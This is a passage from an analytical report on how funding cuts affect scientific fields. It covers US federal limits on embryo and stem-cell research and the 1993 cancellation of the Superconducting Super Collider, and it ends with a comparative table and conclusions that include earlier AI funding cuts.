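President Obama revoked the limit in March 2009. Under the rules NIH adopted that July, stem cell lines of any age qualified for funding if they came from embryos left over from fertility treatment and donated with informed consent and without payment. Obama could not revoke the rider, which Congress renewed two days after his order.

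| Period | Federal money for making a line | Federal money for using a line |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 to August 2001 | No | No grants, though the 1999 opinion allowed them |
| August 2001 to March 2009 | No | Only for lines made before 9 August 2001 |
| July 2009 to January 2026 | No | For any line that met NIH's rules on donation |
| From January 2026 | No | For lines already approved, with no review of new ones |

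Two scientists who worked on adult stem cells, James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, sued to stop the Obama policy. An appeals court let them proceed because the policy would make them compete with embryonic research for grants. In August 2010 Judge Royce Lamberth ordered the government to stop all funding for research on embryonic stem cells. He held that the rider covered the research as well as the making of the cells, because making them was an integral step in the research. Bush's policy would also have violated the rider under this reasoning.

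The appeals court suspended the order after 17 days and overturned it in April 2011 by two votes to one. Federal funding depended on whether "research" meant a single project or everything that made the project possible. The majority found the word ambiguous and NIH's reading of it reasonable. The dissenting judge accused her colleagues of "linguistic jujitsu". The case ended in January 2013, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

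### The argument about complicity

The New Atlantis' *Stem Cell Research Funding* (2012) comes from a group that shares the moral objection to destroying embryos. It starts from the premise that nobody has a right to federal money, and that a democracy may weigh moral judgements as well as costs and benefits when deciding what to fund. People who regard an embryo as an early human life think it wrong to destroy one for someone else's benefit. On this view, a government that funds the research commits that wrong in the name of all its citizens, including those who consider it killing.

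This explains why Congress could object so strongly to the research and still leave it legal. Many of the rider's defenders would have welcomed less embryo research, but their main aim was to avoid public complicity in it, and they could achieve that even if private laboratories did not slow down.

Supporters of the research replied that fertility clinics would discard many of the embryos anyway, and that patients with incurable diseases had moral claims too. Bush answered the point about leftover embryos by announcing his first veto alongside children whose parents had adopted them as embryos. The rider's defenders have more trouble explaining why the government may fund research on cells if it would be wrong to fund their creation. Leon Kass, the bioethicist who advised Bush, thought it could if the embryos were already dead and the government did nothing to encourage the destruction of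 more. Bush's policy excluded cell lines made after a cut-off date, which was meant to ensure this. Obama's policy has no such date, so a laboratory making a new line can expect federally funded scientists to use it. Someone who accepts Kass's argument can therefore support Bush's policy and oppose Obama's, although the courts allowed funding under both.

### How far American research fell behind

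In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Furman, Murray and Stern made the most careful estimate of what happened after 2001. They took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells from a list NIH drew up in June 2001. For each year until 2007, they counted the papers that cited these 16, separating those by American authors from the rest.

Other countries were catching up with the United States in many sciences, so a falling American share would not have proved much. The researchers therefore compared stem cells with RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that American scientists had also pioneered in 1998. It attracted similar excitement and was free of political restrictions. In simplified form, they calculated

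relative output = (U_s / F_s) ÷ (U_r / F_r)

where U_s is the growth in American papers building on the stem cell discoveries and F_s the growth in foreign ones. U_r and F_r are the same quantities for RNA interference. A result of 1 means that the policy made no difference. Suppose American stem cell papers doubled while foreign ones quadrupled, and RNA interference papers tripled everywhere. The result would be (2/4) ÷ (3/3), or 0.5, a shortfall of 50% in a field whose American output had doubled. The full model also adjusts for the year and for the age of each cited paper.

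By this measure, American output was 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below in 2002–03 and 29% below in 2004–07. In 2007 alone, the difference was too small to detect statistically. Jason Owen-Smith and Jennifer McCormick had earlier searched for stem cell papers by keyword and found that the American share began to decline in 2001. Their data stopped in 2004, before most of the recovery.

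Bush announced his policy in August 2001, but papers in this field typically appear six months to a year after a project starts, so most of that year's shortfall must have an earlier cause. Furman and colleagues suggest it was the uncertainty that followed the 2000 election. Patents may also have contributed, since Thomson's university held American patents on the cells but no equivalent patents abroad. The researchers discount this because the patent rules did not change when the policy did, but the university received its main patent on the human cells in March 2001.

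The count is also an indirect measure of stem cell research. It can include review articles and ethics essays that cite Thomson but were written by people who have never worked with stem cells, and it misses research that started from entirely new ideas. Still, the result holds when the researchers compare stem cell papers with ordinary papers from the same journals.

Compared with other stem cell research, American embryonic work lagged significantly only in 2002–03. The researchers do not consider this a suitable comparison, because scientists could switch easily between human embryonic cells and adult or animal ones, so the policy probably affected both. *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, in The Scientist, says Bush's policy probably helped research on nonembryonic cells by giving it more federal money. Some of the apparent loss was therefore research moving into neighbouring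 subjects.

These figures measure the effects of Bush's limit and the uncertainty around it, not the effects of the rider, which was in force both before and after 2001. Bush's policy also provided the first federal grants for this research, so the shortfall is relative to the support scientists had expected and to what researchers elsewhere could do.

### Donors, foreign partners and Proposition 71

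NIH spent $294 million on human embryonic stem cell research from 2002 to 2008, or about $42 million a year. The New Atlantis puts NIH's spending from 2009 to 2012 at $562 million, or about $140 million a year, though that figure is partly an estimate. Some of the increase reflects the field's growth, so Bush's limit probably reduced annual funding by less than the full difference of nearly $100 million.

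Furman and colleagues estimate that private funding was roughly as large as federal funding in the years after 2001. That amount would have covered less than half of a gap of that size, and some of it would have come anyway. The money was also concentrated at a few institutions. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Cornell, Stanford and a handful of others each received pledges of more than $10 million.

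Research recovered sooner where more money was available. The top 25 American universities almost fully recovered after 2003, while other American institutions still had not caught up in 2007. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001. Working with a laboratory in Israel or Britain gave Americans access to newer cell lines and another government's funding. A few scientists moved abroad, including Roger Pedersen, who left the University of California for Cambridge in 2001.

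State governments offered much more money but were slower to provide it. In November 2004 California's voters approved Proposition 71, which authorised the state to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research over about ten years, an average of $300 million a year. The federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cells in 2005. But lawsuits delayed California's bond sale until 2007. New Jersey became the first state to award research grants, in December 2005, and even in 2007 laboratories had received only a small part of the money that states had approved. American output had begun to recover in 2004, so donors and foreign partners explain the start of the recovery better than Proposition 71 does.

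State money proved more useful later, when private funders withdrew. In 2010 Geron began the first trial of a treatment made from human embryonic stem cells, for people with spinal cord injuries. Geron stopped the trial a year later to concentrate on cancer drugs, even though California had agreed to lend it $25 million. Another company bought the programme and resumed testing with a California grant. California's voters approved a further $5.5 billion in 2020, eleven years after Obama lifted the limit that helped to justify the first bonds.

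### Two laboratories for one subject

Replacement funding bought less research than the same amount of federal money would have. NIH had often paid for part of an American biologist's building, microscopes and technicians, and none of these could be used for work that NIH was not allowed to fund. A scientist who wanted to study an embryonic stem cell line made after August 2001 therefore needed a second laboratory, with its own equipment and staff, and records showing that the two laboratories shared nothing. Several Harvard professors ran separate laboratories for this reason.

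Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, who studied how embryonic stem cells become brain cells, told The Scientist in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting this work because the restrictions took time and resources away from other things. A wealthy university could bear the expense and inconvenience of a duplicate laboratory, but a scientist with one federal grant and no donors could not start at all. This fits the slower recovery outside the top 25.

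The rider already required the same separation before 2001. Within about a year of the rider's passage, NIH broke off its relationship with Mark Hughes, a pioneer of genetic testing on embryos, after finding that he was using federally funded equipment and staff for embryo work.

The Obama policy removed much of this burden. Laboratories could now use federal money and equipment to study any approved line, regardless of when it was made. They needed separate money and equipment only to make new lines or to study embryos themselves. By January 2026 NIH had approved 503 lines, all made with non-NIH money. The rider evidently did not stop scientists from making cell lines, although nobody knows how many more they would have made without it. It is a greater obstacle for people who study infertility, miscarriage or the first days of development, because they need embryos and cannot use existing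 cell lines instead.

### Reprogrammed adult cells

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi of Kyoto University added four genes to ordinary mouse cells and turned them into cells that closely resembled embryonic stem cells. Yamanaka's group and Thomson's each did the same with human cells in 2007. These cells, called induced pluripotent stem cells, require no embryo. They can be made from a patient's own skin or blood, in which case they carry that patient's genes.

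Defenders of Bush's policy have claimed some credit. The policy was partly intended to encourage such alternatives. In 2005 the President's Council on Bioethics published a paper on four possible ways to get pluripotent cells without destroying embryos, including reprogramming adult cells. In June 2007 Bush ordered NIH to expand its funding for this kind of research.

The order came ten months after the mouse result, however, and Yamanaka worked in Japan with Japanese funding. He did have moral reasons for seeking an alternative to embryos, and has described looking at one through a microscope at a friend's fertility clinic and thinking of his daughters. Japan also had strict rules on human embryonic cells. But even without these reasons, he could have wanted cells that matched the patient, which was the goal of much cloning research at the time.

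Reprogramming also depended on research with embryonic cells. Yamanaka began with 24 candidate genes, chosen largely for what they did in mouse embryonic stem cells, and removed them one at a time to find the four that were needed. Scientists then had to compare the new cells with embryonic ones to check whether the method had worked. The American restrictions may have encouraged laboratories to adopt the method quickly, but they probably had little to do with its discovery. A worldwide ban on embryonic research, including in mice, would probably have delayed the discovery.

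Reprogrammed cells have since given NIH a scientific reason to reconsider its support for embryonic stem cells. In January 2026, NIH stopped reviewing new embryonic lines while it assessed whether scientists still needed them, and it confirmed that its grantees may not make lines from embryos (NIH 2026). It had approved no new line since December 2023. Its funding for embryonic cells had been roughly level since 2019, while its funding for reprogrammed cells kept rising. The day before it paused reviews, NIH had announced that it would end the use of human fetal tissue in research it supports.

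The Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, welcomed the review in its *Public Comment* (2026). The ISSCR, the main international society for stem cell scientists, urged NIH to keep investing. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause* (2026), the society also asked for the pause to end because it thought the pause could disrupt clinical research on neurological and metabolic diseases. The pause should have little immediate effect, since the approved lines remain available and some are still valuable. For example, a Parkinson's disease treatment that reached late-stage trials in 2025 uses nerve cells grown from one of Thomson's original 1998 lines.

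### Fertility medicine without federal research money

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises eggs outside the body and transfers an embryo to the womb, developed in the United States with almost no federal research funding. The first American IVF baby was born in 1981, and the method now accounts for more than 2% of American births. Patients paid for most of this growth. A field that can sell its results directly to the public can expand without government grants, at least once someone has shown that the method works. British researchers had shown that IVF worked with the birth of the first IVF baby in 1978.

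Private money paid mainly for what clinics could sell. Many clinics began testing embryos for the wrong number of chromosomes, hoping to choose those most likely to produce a baby. They sold these tests for years before a large trial, published in 2019, found no overall improvement in pregnancy rates. With public funding, someone might have run that trial sooner. NIH has no commercial interest in the tests, and it could have required clinics to share their data.

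Federal grants also come with ethical review and other conditions, so keeping NIH out removed one way of supervising embryo research. Clinics must report their success rates under a 1992 law, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires infection screening for donated eggs and sperm, but no federal agency licenses American embryo research. Since 1991, a British regulator has licensed both fertility clinics and embryo research, whoever pays for them. Congress could likewise have regulated private research without funding it, but abortion politics made legislators reluctant to do either. It is therefore hard to blame the rider for the whole gap in American oversight.

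Orchid, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight now sell much more ambitious tests, which analyse the genomes of IVF embryos and estimate their risk of common diseases. Some of these companies also predict traits such as height or intelligence. Each prediction adds up the small effects of many genes, and geneticists disagree about whether it is accurate enough to help parents choose. In 2025 a company called Preventive announced about $30 million in private funding to study whether scientists can safely edit the genes of embryos.

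The Dickey-Wicker rider cannot stop any of these companies, because they do not need federal money. Since December 2015, Congress has used a different rider to bar the FDA from considering any application for a trial that would start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. No company can lawfully run such a trial without the FDA's permission, so this rider works as a ban even on privately funded trials. Researchers can still edit embryos in the laboratory with private funds, as a group in Oregon did in 2017 to correct a mutation that causes heart disease.

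## The cancelled Superconducting Super Collider

Much of particle physics depends on a few enormous machines that governments pay for. Unlike fertility clinics, which could expand without federal research money because patients paid them, particle physicists have nothing comparable to sell. In October 1993 Congress cancelled what would have been the largest of these machines, the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) in Texas, after the federal government and the state had spent about $2 billion on it. Nobody else offered to finish it, and the centre of the field moved to Europe.

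### Why the ring had to be so large

A collider accelerates two beams of particles in opposite directions and crashes them into each other. Some of the energy turns into new particles, and heavier particles take more energy to make. The SSC's protons would have collided at 40 TeV (trillion electron volts), more than 20 times the energy of the Tevatron at Fermilab, near Chicago. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has a design energy of 14 TeV. A proton consists of smaller particles that share its energy, so only about a tenth of the total is available for making new particles (Riordan, 2016, *A bridge too far*).

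The main target was the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted as part of their explanation of how other particles get mass. Nobody knew how heavy it was, so the SSC's designers chose an energy at which they expected to find either the Higgs or whatever gave particles mass in its place.

High energy needs a large ring because magnets have to keep bending the protons' path into a circle. Roughly,

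E ≈ 0.3 × B × R

where E is the energy of one proton in TeV, B is the strength of the magnets in tesla, and R is the radius of the bend in kilometres. With the SSC's 6.8-tesla magnets, a 20 TeV proton needs a radius of about 9.8 km, which makes a circle of 62 km. Stretches without bending magnets brought the planned ring to 87 km. Doubling the energy with the same magnets would mean doubling the ring.

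Particle physicists therefore share a few machines. About 100 institutions were helping to build just one of the SSC's detectors, according to Hsu's *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper.

### From $4.4 billion to $11 billion

President Reagan approved the project in January 1987 and told the physicists to "throw deep". Its estimated cost was then $4.4 billion, according to Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994). The estimate rose to $5.9 billion two years later and $8.3 billion two years after that. Other official figures for the same years differ, and GAO warned in *Federal Research* (1991) that the estimates were not always comparable because some left out part of the cost or covered a different period.

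The magnets caused the largest single increase in cost. In 1989 new calculations showed that the collider might not reach its intended collision rate, and fixing this would cost about $2 billion. Wolfgang Panofsky, the founding director of Stanford's accelerator laboratory, suggested reducing the energy to 35 TeV to save hundreds of millions of dollars. An advisory panel unanimously kept 40 TeV, for fear of missing the Higgs boson. Riordan thinks politics mattered too, because Congress might have asked why Americans didn't simply join the LHC if the machine were smaller.

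By June 1993 the collider's estimated cost had passed $11 billion. GAO's *Federal Research* (1993) found that the Energy Department's official figure of $8.25 billion left out $1.2 billion that the department expected other sources to pay, and that limits on yearly funding would add another $1.6–2.4 billion. Congress's limits therefore caused some of the overrun it complained about, because a slower project has to pay its staff for longer. The Clinton administration proposed extending construction by another three years to reduce yearly costs.

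But the builders had also lost track of their costs. GAO (1993) projected in February that design services and ordinary construction would exceed their $1.26 billion budget by $630 million, or 50%. The contractor had given low priority to a computerised system for tracking costs and schedules, and GAO did not expect it to be complete before July.

Energy Secretary James Watkins, a retired admiral, distrusted academics as managers and brought in an executive from the construction industry. The physicists often clashed with the engineers, many of whom came from defence companies and worked differently. Watkins's local representative had about 100 staff and reported directly to Washington, bypassing the laboratory's director, Roy Schwitters. Schwitters reportedly called the Energy Department's supervision "the revenge of the C students". John Rees, a physicist from Stanford's accelerator laboratory,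 took over as project manager in 1992 and controlled costs better, but by then many members of Congress had stopped trusting the project.

### The partners who never paid

In 1990 the House of Representatives passed a bill that capped federal spending on the collider at $5 billion and required foreign countries to cover 20% of the cost. The Energy Department was counting on $2.6 billion from Texas and foreign governments, according to Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* (2013). Texas promised $900 million, which left $1.7 billion to find abroad. India pledged $50 million, about 3% of the amount needed from abroad. No other country pledged money, though Russia and China sent some equipment and materials.

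Other governments had little reason to contribute. Reagan's energy secretary had introduced the SSC as "an American project" with American leadership, and officials asked foreigners to help pay for it only afterwards. They even ruled out a site on the border of New York and Canada that came with an offer of cheap Canadian electricity. The Europeans were also planning their own collider.

That left Japan as a possible contributor, but neither Reagan nor the first President Bush asked its leaders directly for money. In early 1993 Clinton's energy secretary drafted a letter requesting $1 billion. Clinton's advisers objected that it might seem to rank the collider above other things the United States wanted from Japan, such as aid to Russia, and he never sent it.

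### Which explanation fits best

In 1989 the House voted 331–92 to go ahead with construction. In 1993 it voted 280–150 to stop, and that October it voted 282–143 to reject a compromise bill that fully funded the project, as The Scientist reported. About 70 members would have had to change sides to reverse the October vote, so no single grievance is likely to explain it.

Cost seems to explain only part of the cancellation. More than two thirds of the 114 new members of the House opposed the SSC, and many of those opponents had promised to reduce the deficit. Steven Weinberg, a Nobel laureate who lobbied for the SSC, thought that members needed a symbolic cut and chose a project their voters neither understood nor cared about. But the International Space Station, which competed with the SSC for money, cost much more and survived. It had the support of NASA's operations in Texas and of foreign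 partners. CERN also finished the LHC, even though its cost rose from 2.8 billion to 4.3 billion Swiss francs between 1996 and 2009.

Poor management made the project's cost harder to defend, but the worst disputes began after the federal government had imposed its own managers. Those disputes resulted partly from declining trust, and then reduced it further.

The end of the Cold War probably weakened support for the project without deciding its fate. The historian Daniel Kevles argues in *Good-bye to the SSC* that American physicists owed much of their influence after 1945 to their association with national security. By 1993 it was hard to justify the SSC on those grounds, and in *Federal Research* (1993) the GAO expected no direct security benefit from it. But a recession and worries about the deficit came in the same years, so the voting record can't show how much each cause mattered.

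Some physicists opposed the project because they feared it would take money from other fields. James Krumhansl, president of the American Physical Society in 1989, told Representative Sherwood Boehlert that its value was "highly overrated", and Boehlert says this made him a vocal opponent. Such criticism made it easier for members of Congress to vote against the SSC without seeming hostile to science, but there is little evidence that it changed dozens of votes by itself.

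Riordan, who co-wrote a history of the project, concludes that it was too big for one country. This is the most convincing explanation, because it also accounts for the survival of the space station and the LHC. Both had partners who shared the cost and would have objected to a cancellation. A Japanese contribution might still have come too late, and Riordan says only that it could "perhaps" have saved the SSC.

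### Where the people and the money went

When the project was cancelled, contractors had dug about 23 km of tunnel and completed roughly a fifth of the work. Congress set aside $640 million to close it down. The laboratory dismissed nearly 2,000 scientists and other staff within about two months. According to Hsu, the project had paid for more than 7,000 jobs, presumably including contractors. Scientific American reports that another 13,000 expected jobs were never created.

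The SSC laboratory in Texas employed about 150 high-energy physicists. Fermilab's director, who also ran the closure, planned to hire 18 of them. Physics Today (1995) cites a survey by Science in which about half of the SSC's physicists had found work outside the field. At least one went into finance. On those figures, particle physics lost roughly 75 of the laboratory's physicists. Many more physicists had worked on the SSC from universities and other laboratories, and most of them kept their jobs.

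The damage at universities was smaller but widespread. Harvard lost about $500,000 and laid off two engineers. Harvard, Tufts and Brandeis had built an assembly line for detector parts, and Congress stopped the project two and a half weeks before mass production was due to start. One of the Tufts physicists decided to move to a neighbouring subject, neutrinos from space, partly to avoid constant travel to Europe.

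Some of the departures might have happened anyway, because the yearly threat of cancellation was already driving people away. Before the final vote, Hoke's *Erosion Of Congressional Support For Supercollider Frustrates, Angers Nation's High-Energy Physicists* described recruitment problems at the SSC and top younger physicists who were considering moves to CERN.

The rest of American particle physics got no obvious compensation for the cancellation. Sheldon Glashow, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, expected that physicists would have to live within the existing budget. The American Physical Society's division for accelerator physics had 361 fewer members in 2013 than in 1993, although the cancellation is only one possible cause.

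Physicists in other fields who had hoped to gain from the cancellation had no claim on the savings. Congress approves money one year at a time, so it had never set aside most of the remaining $9 billion and could not transfer it. Congress cancelled the collider to cut the deficit, and most of the first year's money went on closing the site. Congress was generous to technology programmes in the same budget, according to a headline in Physics Today's *What's left of the Superconducting Super Collider*. This shows that Congress preferred practical research, but not that it used the collider's money to pay for it.

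### The move to CERN

CERN had been planning the LHC since 1984. It already had experienced staff, a 27 km tunnel that housed another collider, and older accelerators that could feed the LHC. Riordan estimates that starting from nothing in Texas added about $2 billion to the SSC's cost. CERN's *Superconducting Super Collider project cancelled* notes that the cancellation left the LHC as the only candidate for a new high-energy proton collider.

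Canelli (2026) writes in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* that CERN's council approved the LHC 14 months after Congress cancelled the SSC. She does not think the cancellation caused the approval, because the LHC's design was already mature. The council gave the final go-ahead in 1996, once countries outside CERN, including the United States, Japan, Russia and India, had promised money or equipment.

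Some members were also reluctant to pay for the LHC, and CERN shed about 800 permanent staff over the construction period to absorb the cost. But the project did not need a new majority in a legislature every year, and CERN's council, which represents government ministries, usually works by consensus. A large overrun in 2001 therefore led to negotiations instead of a public vote on whether to stop.

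The United States eventually contributed about half a billion dollars to the LHC, less than a twentieth of what the SSC would have cost. This gave American physicists access to the world's leading collider, although they had lost control over its design. In the accounting used earlier, the SSC itself received no replacement funding, but a laboratory with other sponsors took up the main question it was meant to answer. The LHC began operating in 2009, and in July 2012 its physicists announced that they had found the Higgs boson.

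### How much earlier the SSC might have found the Higgs

In July 1992 the Energy Department still planned to finish the SSC in 1999, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992). The LHC's physicists needed about three years of operation to find the Higgs. If the SSC had kept to its schedule and its physicists had needed as long, they would have found it in about 2002, ten years before CERN did. The three-year extension that the Clinton administration proposed would have moved that date to 2005, and another three years of delay would have moved it to 2008. The cancellation therefore probably delayed the discovery by four to ten years, with seven as a reasonable middle estimate.

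The physicist Ryszard Stroynowski has estimated that the cancellation delayed the discovery of the Higgs boson by 10 or even 15 years, according to Voice Media Group's *How Texas Came Within an Atom’s Breadth of Discovering the God Particle*. Fifteen years is too long, since it would put the discovery in 1997, before the SSC was due to run.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. In June 1993 the builders still had more than 80% of the project to complete, including mass production of the magnets, which they considered high-risk. By one physicist's calculation, the SSC would also have produced only about half as many Higgs bosons as the LHC, so the search might have taken longer. But it might have gone faster, because physicists found the Higgs with the LHC running at only about half its design energy.

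The estimate also depends on what Americans would have built otherwise. The Higgs was light enough for a much smaller collider to find. Riordan thinks that a 20 TeV machine, or an upgrade at Fermilab costing about $1 billion, would probably have survived the budget cuts and found the Higgs long before 2012. If he is right, the delay began with the decision to aim for 40 TeV, before Congress voted to cancel the project.

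More than three decades after the cancellation, no collider has come close to the SSC's planned 40 TeV. However long the LHC runs, it cannot produce particles that need more energy than its collisions provide. CERN's proposed successor, the Future Circular Collider, would have a 91 km ring and start by colliding electrons with their antiparticles, which allows more precise measurements. A later proton machine in the same tunnel could reach more than twice the SSC's energy. The first stage would open only in the late 2040s, so the SSC's energy range will probably stay out of reach until at least the 2050s, half a century after the planned opening in Texas. Nobody knows whether there is anything new to find in that range, so it is impossible to say how much physics has lost.

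### Why no company or donor stepped in

An opinion piece in The Texas Observer (August 1993) warned that if governments did not pay, international corporations might do so and then patent the final theory of physics, but no corporation tried.

An investor would have needed about $9 billion, plus the cost of running the machine, and would have waited at least six years for the first results. Those results would have been facts about nature, which physicists publish and nobody can own. Such laboratories do produce useful inventions, but usually as by-products. The World Wide Web began at CERN in 1989, and most of the people who grew rich from it had not funded an accelerator. A company interested in superconducting magnets could develop them for far less than a collider would cost.

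Among companies, the SSC's suppliers cared most about the project. General Dynamics was preparing a magnet factory in Louisiana, and Westinghouse was working on magnets in Texas. Contractors formed a lobbying group to save the project because they wanted the government to remain their customer. IBM had continued speech research in the 1970s because it hoped to sell more computers, but no company stood to gain similarly from proton collisions.

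The lack of a product was probably a bigger obstacle to private funding than the price. Companies now spend larger sums on computers for AI because they expect to earn the money back. Donors don't need a return, but $9 billion was a lot for any of them to give to one experiment.

### Private pledges and China's delay

In December 2025 CERN announced that private donors had pledged €860 million (about $1 billion) towards the FCC, the first time in its history that private donors had offered money for a collider. The donors were the entrepreneurs John Elkann and Xavier Niel, the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, and a fund belonging to Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Because the pledges are philanthropic, they don't contradict the view that investors have no reason to pay.

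CERN needs about €16 billion, according to WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026), and the pledges would cover only 5% of it. The physics blog 4gravitons' *For Newtonmas, One Seventeenth of a New Collider* (2025) calls the gift a nudge to governments, which can now get the collider for slightly less than they expected.

Governments would still pay for most of it. Physics World reports that CERN's member states are expected to contribute at least two thirds. Fountas (2026), the president of CERN's council, writes in *Regrouping for success* that the European Commission's draft budget includes another €3 billion. If the members paid exactly two thirds and both the Commission's money and the private pledges arrived, CERN would still be about €1.5 billion short.

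The members have not agreed to pay their part. In May 2026 the council unanimously named the FCC as its preferred next collider, but it asked for a workable funding plan and left the decision on construction until 2028 (CERN, 2026). Germany, the largest contributor, doubts whether the project is affordable. *Inside the multibillion-dollar battle for CERN's future* (Castelvecchi, 2025) puts CERN's yearly budget at almost 1.5 billion Swiss francs, so the FCC would cost roughly ten years' worth. Fountas mentions a reduced version as the fallback, which the SSC's planners rejected as an option in 1990.

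China has postponed a similar collider, the Circular Electron–Positron Collider. Its designers finished the technical plans in October 2025, but the government did not include the project in its 2026–2030 plan, according to CERN Courier's *CEPC matures, but approval is on hold* (2025). Fabiola Gianotti, then CERN's director-general, said the Chinese Academy of Sciences had chosen a smaller, lower-energy machine instead (Taipei Times, 2025). In a letter quoted by Lou (2026), the project's leaders say they can no longer start studying the Higgs before 2040, as they had hoped.

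The Chinese physicists have not turned to private investors. They plan to ask the government again in 2030. If CERN has approved the FCC by then, they would instead give up their own collider and try to join the European one. American physicists also turned to a European project after 1993, but that project was nearly ready for approval, whereas the FCC still lacks much of its funding.

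## What decides whether a funding cut slows a field

The six cases differ widely in size, motive and outcome. Machine translation and speech recognition have separate rows because different organisations kept each going.

| Case | Motive | Money withdrawn | Who replaced it | What slowed | What moved elsewhere | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, US, 1966 | Disappointment with quality and cost | Nearly all US government money, at most about half the world total | Few American funders | American research | Research continued in Canada, Europe and Japan | About 20 years in the US, probably much less worldwide |
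| Speech recognition, US, 1976 | Disputed test results, doubts about military value | DARPA's $3 million a year, share unknown | IBM and briefly Exxon, for their own reasons | University research and training | Researchers joined companies | Eight years without large DARPA funding, little delay to products |
| British AI, 1973 | Disappointment, quarrels at Edinburgh | A large share, amount unknown | Mainly Edinburgh's university | Robotics | Researchers went abroad or into cognitive science | Perhaps 5–10 years for robotics |
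| US defence research, 1969 | Belief that civilian agencies should fund science | About 2% of the Pentagon's basic research money | NSF, in part | Military-funded nuclear physics and pure mathematics | Arecibo and some computer science went to NSF | About a year for the strict rule, longer for the pressure to do applied work |
| Strategic Computing, US, 1988–90 | Tight budgets, lost faith in expert systems | 6–10% of federal AI spending | Civilian agencies, in small part | Expert systems, openings for students | Business use continued under other names | About a decade, largely for commercial reasons |
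| Embryo research, US, since 1996 | Moral objection | All federal money, though hardly any had started | Patients, companies, donors, states | Studies of embryos, and stem cell research under Bush's limit | Foreign laboratories, adult and reprogrammed cells | Rider still in force, stem cell shortfall mostly gone by 2007 |
| Superconducting Super Collider, US, 1993 | Cost and the deficit | All the project's remaining money, about $9 billion | Nobody | The search for the Higgs boson | The centre of the field went to CERN | 4–10 years for the Higgs, still going on for higher energies |

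The figures for money withdrawn are the weakest part of this comparison. The defence figure is a share of the Pentagon's own spending, not of any field's total funding, and the histories of British AI give no yearly totals. The net loss is unknown in every case, so an explanation has to rely on who else could have paid and what happened afterwards.

### Six conditions that make a cut worse

A cut can do the most damage where one funder dominates. British AI researchers who lost the Science Research Council's support, for example, had few other places to apply. Having several funders makes a field safer if they decide independently. Three American agencies paid for machine translation, but they relied on the same committee's advice and mostly left together. Strategic Computing is an exception to the pattern of a dominant funder. DARPA's cut removed at most a tenth of federal AI spending and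 the field still shrank, but its customers were leaving regardless of the cut.

A field with no product to sell is also more vulnerable, as the Super Collider shows. *Lessons from History* (1999), a chapter in the National Research Council's history of computing, explains why companies often won't replace government funding. They have little reason to pay for research when the return is distant and uncertain, or when competitors could use the results just as easily. After Ivan Sutherland's early work on virtual reality at Harvard, which defence agencies supported, General Electric and a few other companies started programmes but soon realised that products were many years away. Universities with federal money continued the research, and film and video game companies invested once the technology was good enough to use.

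Sales evidently do more to keep a technology in use than to sustain research on it. Companies kept selling machine translation systems after 1966, but the field still suffered. The systems used old technology, and the sales paid for little new research. Fertility clinics likewise sold embryo tests for years before researchers checked in a large trial whether the tests improved pregnancy rates.

The Super Collider's cancellation was especially damaging because the project depended on a single large machine that couldn't do physics until it was finished. The Arecibo radio telescope was also a single large machine, but it was already built when NSF took it over from the Pentagon, so NSF only had to run it. Such projects are most vulnerable between the start of construction and the first results. Designers also have some choice about how much a project depends on one machine. Carnegie Mellon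 kept working on driverless vehicles with a converted van after DARPA gave up its expensive one, and a smaller American collider might have survived the budget cuts of the 1990s.

British AI also had few laboratories, so the trouble at Edinburgh affected much of the country's research. American speech recognition depended on even fewer between 1976 and 1984, but it made good progress because IBM wanted to sell mainframes. When research is this concentrated, a field can do well or badly depending on the circumstances of one or two organisations.

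Whether the surrounding discipline is growing may matter as much as the number of laboratories. Federal support for university computer science grew from $65 million in 1976 to $350 million in 1995, after adjusting for inflation, according to the National Research Council. An AI researcher who lost a grant in those years had new departments to join and related projects to work on. American particle physicists did not have a similarly growing discipline to turn to after 1993.

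If no other country will pay, the research may stop. No government has paid for a collider at the Super Collider's planned energy, and physics at that energy has waited for more than three decades. CERN paid for a machine that could find the Higgs boson, so that search was delayed much less. But foreign funding does more to protect the field than to protect the country that made the cut. American stem cell research fell behind while laboratories elsewhere continued, although Americans with foreign partners lost less. Foreign money also doesn't guarantee progress, since most of the groups that continued with machine translation spent it on hand-written rules that never worked well.

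The length of a funding cut is a poor guide to the damage it does. American machine translation lost funding for a long time and had a long decline, as one would expect. But the Dickey-Wicker rider has lasted thirty years, and laboratories still made more than 500 embryonic stem cell lines without NIH money. The strict version of the Mansfield Amendment applied for only about a year, yet the Air Force closed its nuclear physics programme during that time.

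Six cases are too few to show how much each of the six conditions matters. A cut seems to do the most damage when a field has one public funder and no customer willing to pay for the research itself. British robotics and the Super Collider met both conditions and had the clearest delays. American machine translation research came close to meeting both, and it declined for about twenty years. More of the work continued where patients, donors or a computer company had their own reasons to pay.

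### Why disappointment fades and moral objections last

Governments eventually resumed funding all the AI subjects they had cut because of disappointment, after gaps of eight to about twenty years. They did so partly because results had improved: statistical methods had made speech recognition better, and expert systems had found buyers by the early 1980s. Fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project probably mattered at least as much. A government that cuts funding out of disappointment expects the research not to pay off, and either new results or a competitor's confidence can change that expectation.

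Good results are much less likely to sway people who object on moral grounds. Someone who thinks it wrong to destroy an embryo will still think so after the research produces a treatment. A scientific success can even weaken the case for lifting the restriction, as happened when reprogrammed cells gave scientists an alternative to embryos.

The rider has lasted partly because it is harder to remove than a presidential policy. President Bush's limit on stem cell funding rested on the same objection but lasted less than eight years, and a new president could revoke it with an order. The rider is part of a yearly spending law, so removing it requires a majority in Congress willing to debate it while a whole department's budget is pending.

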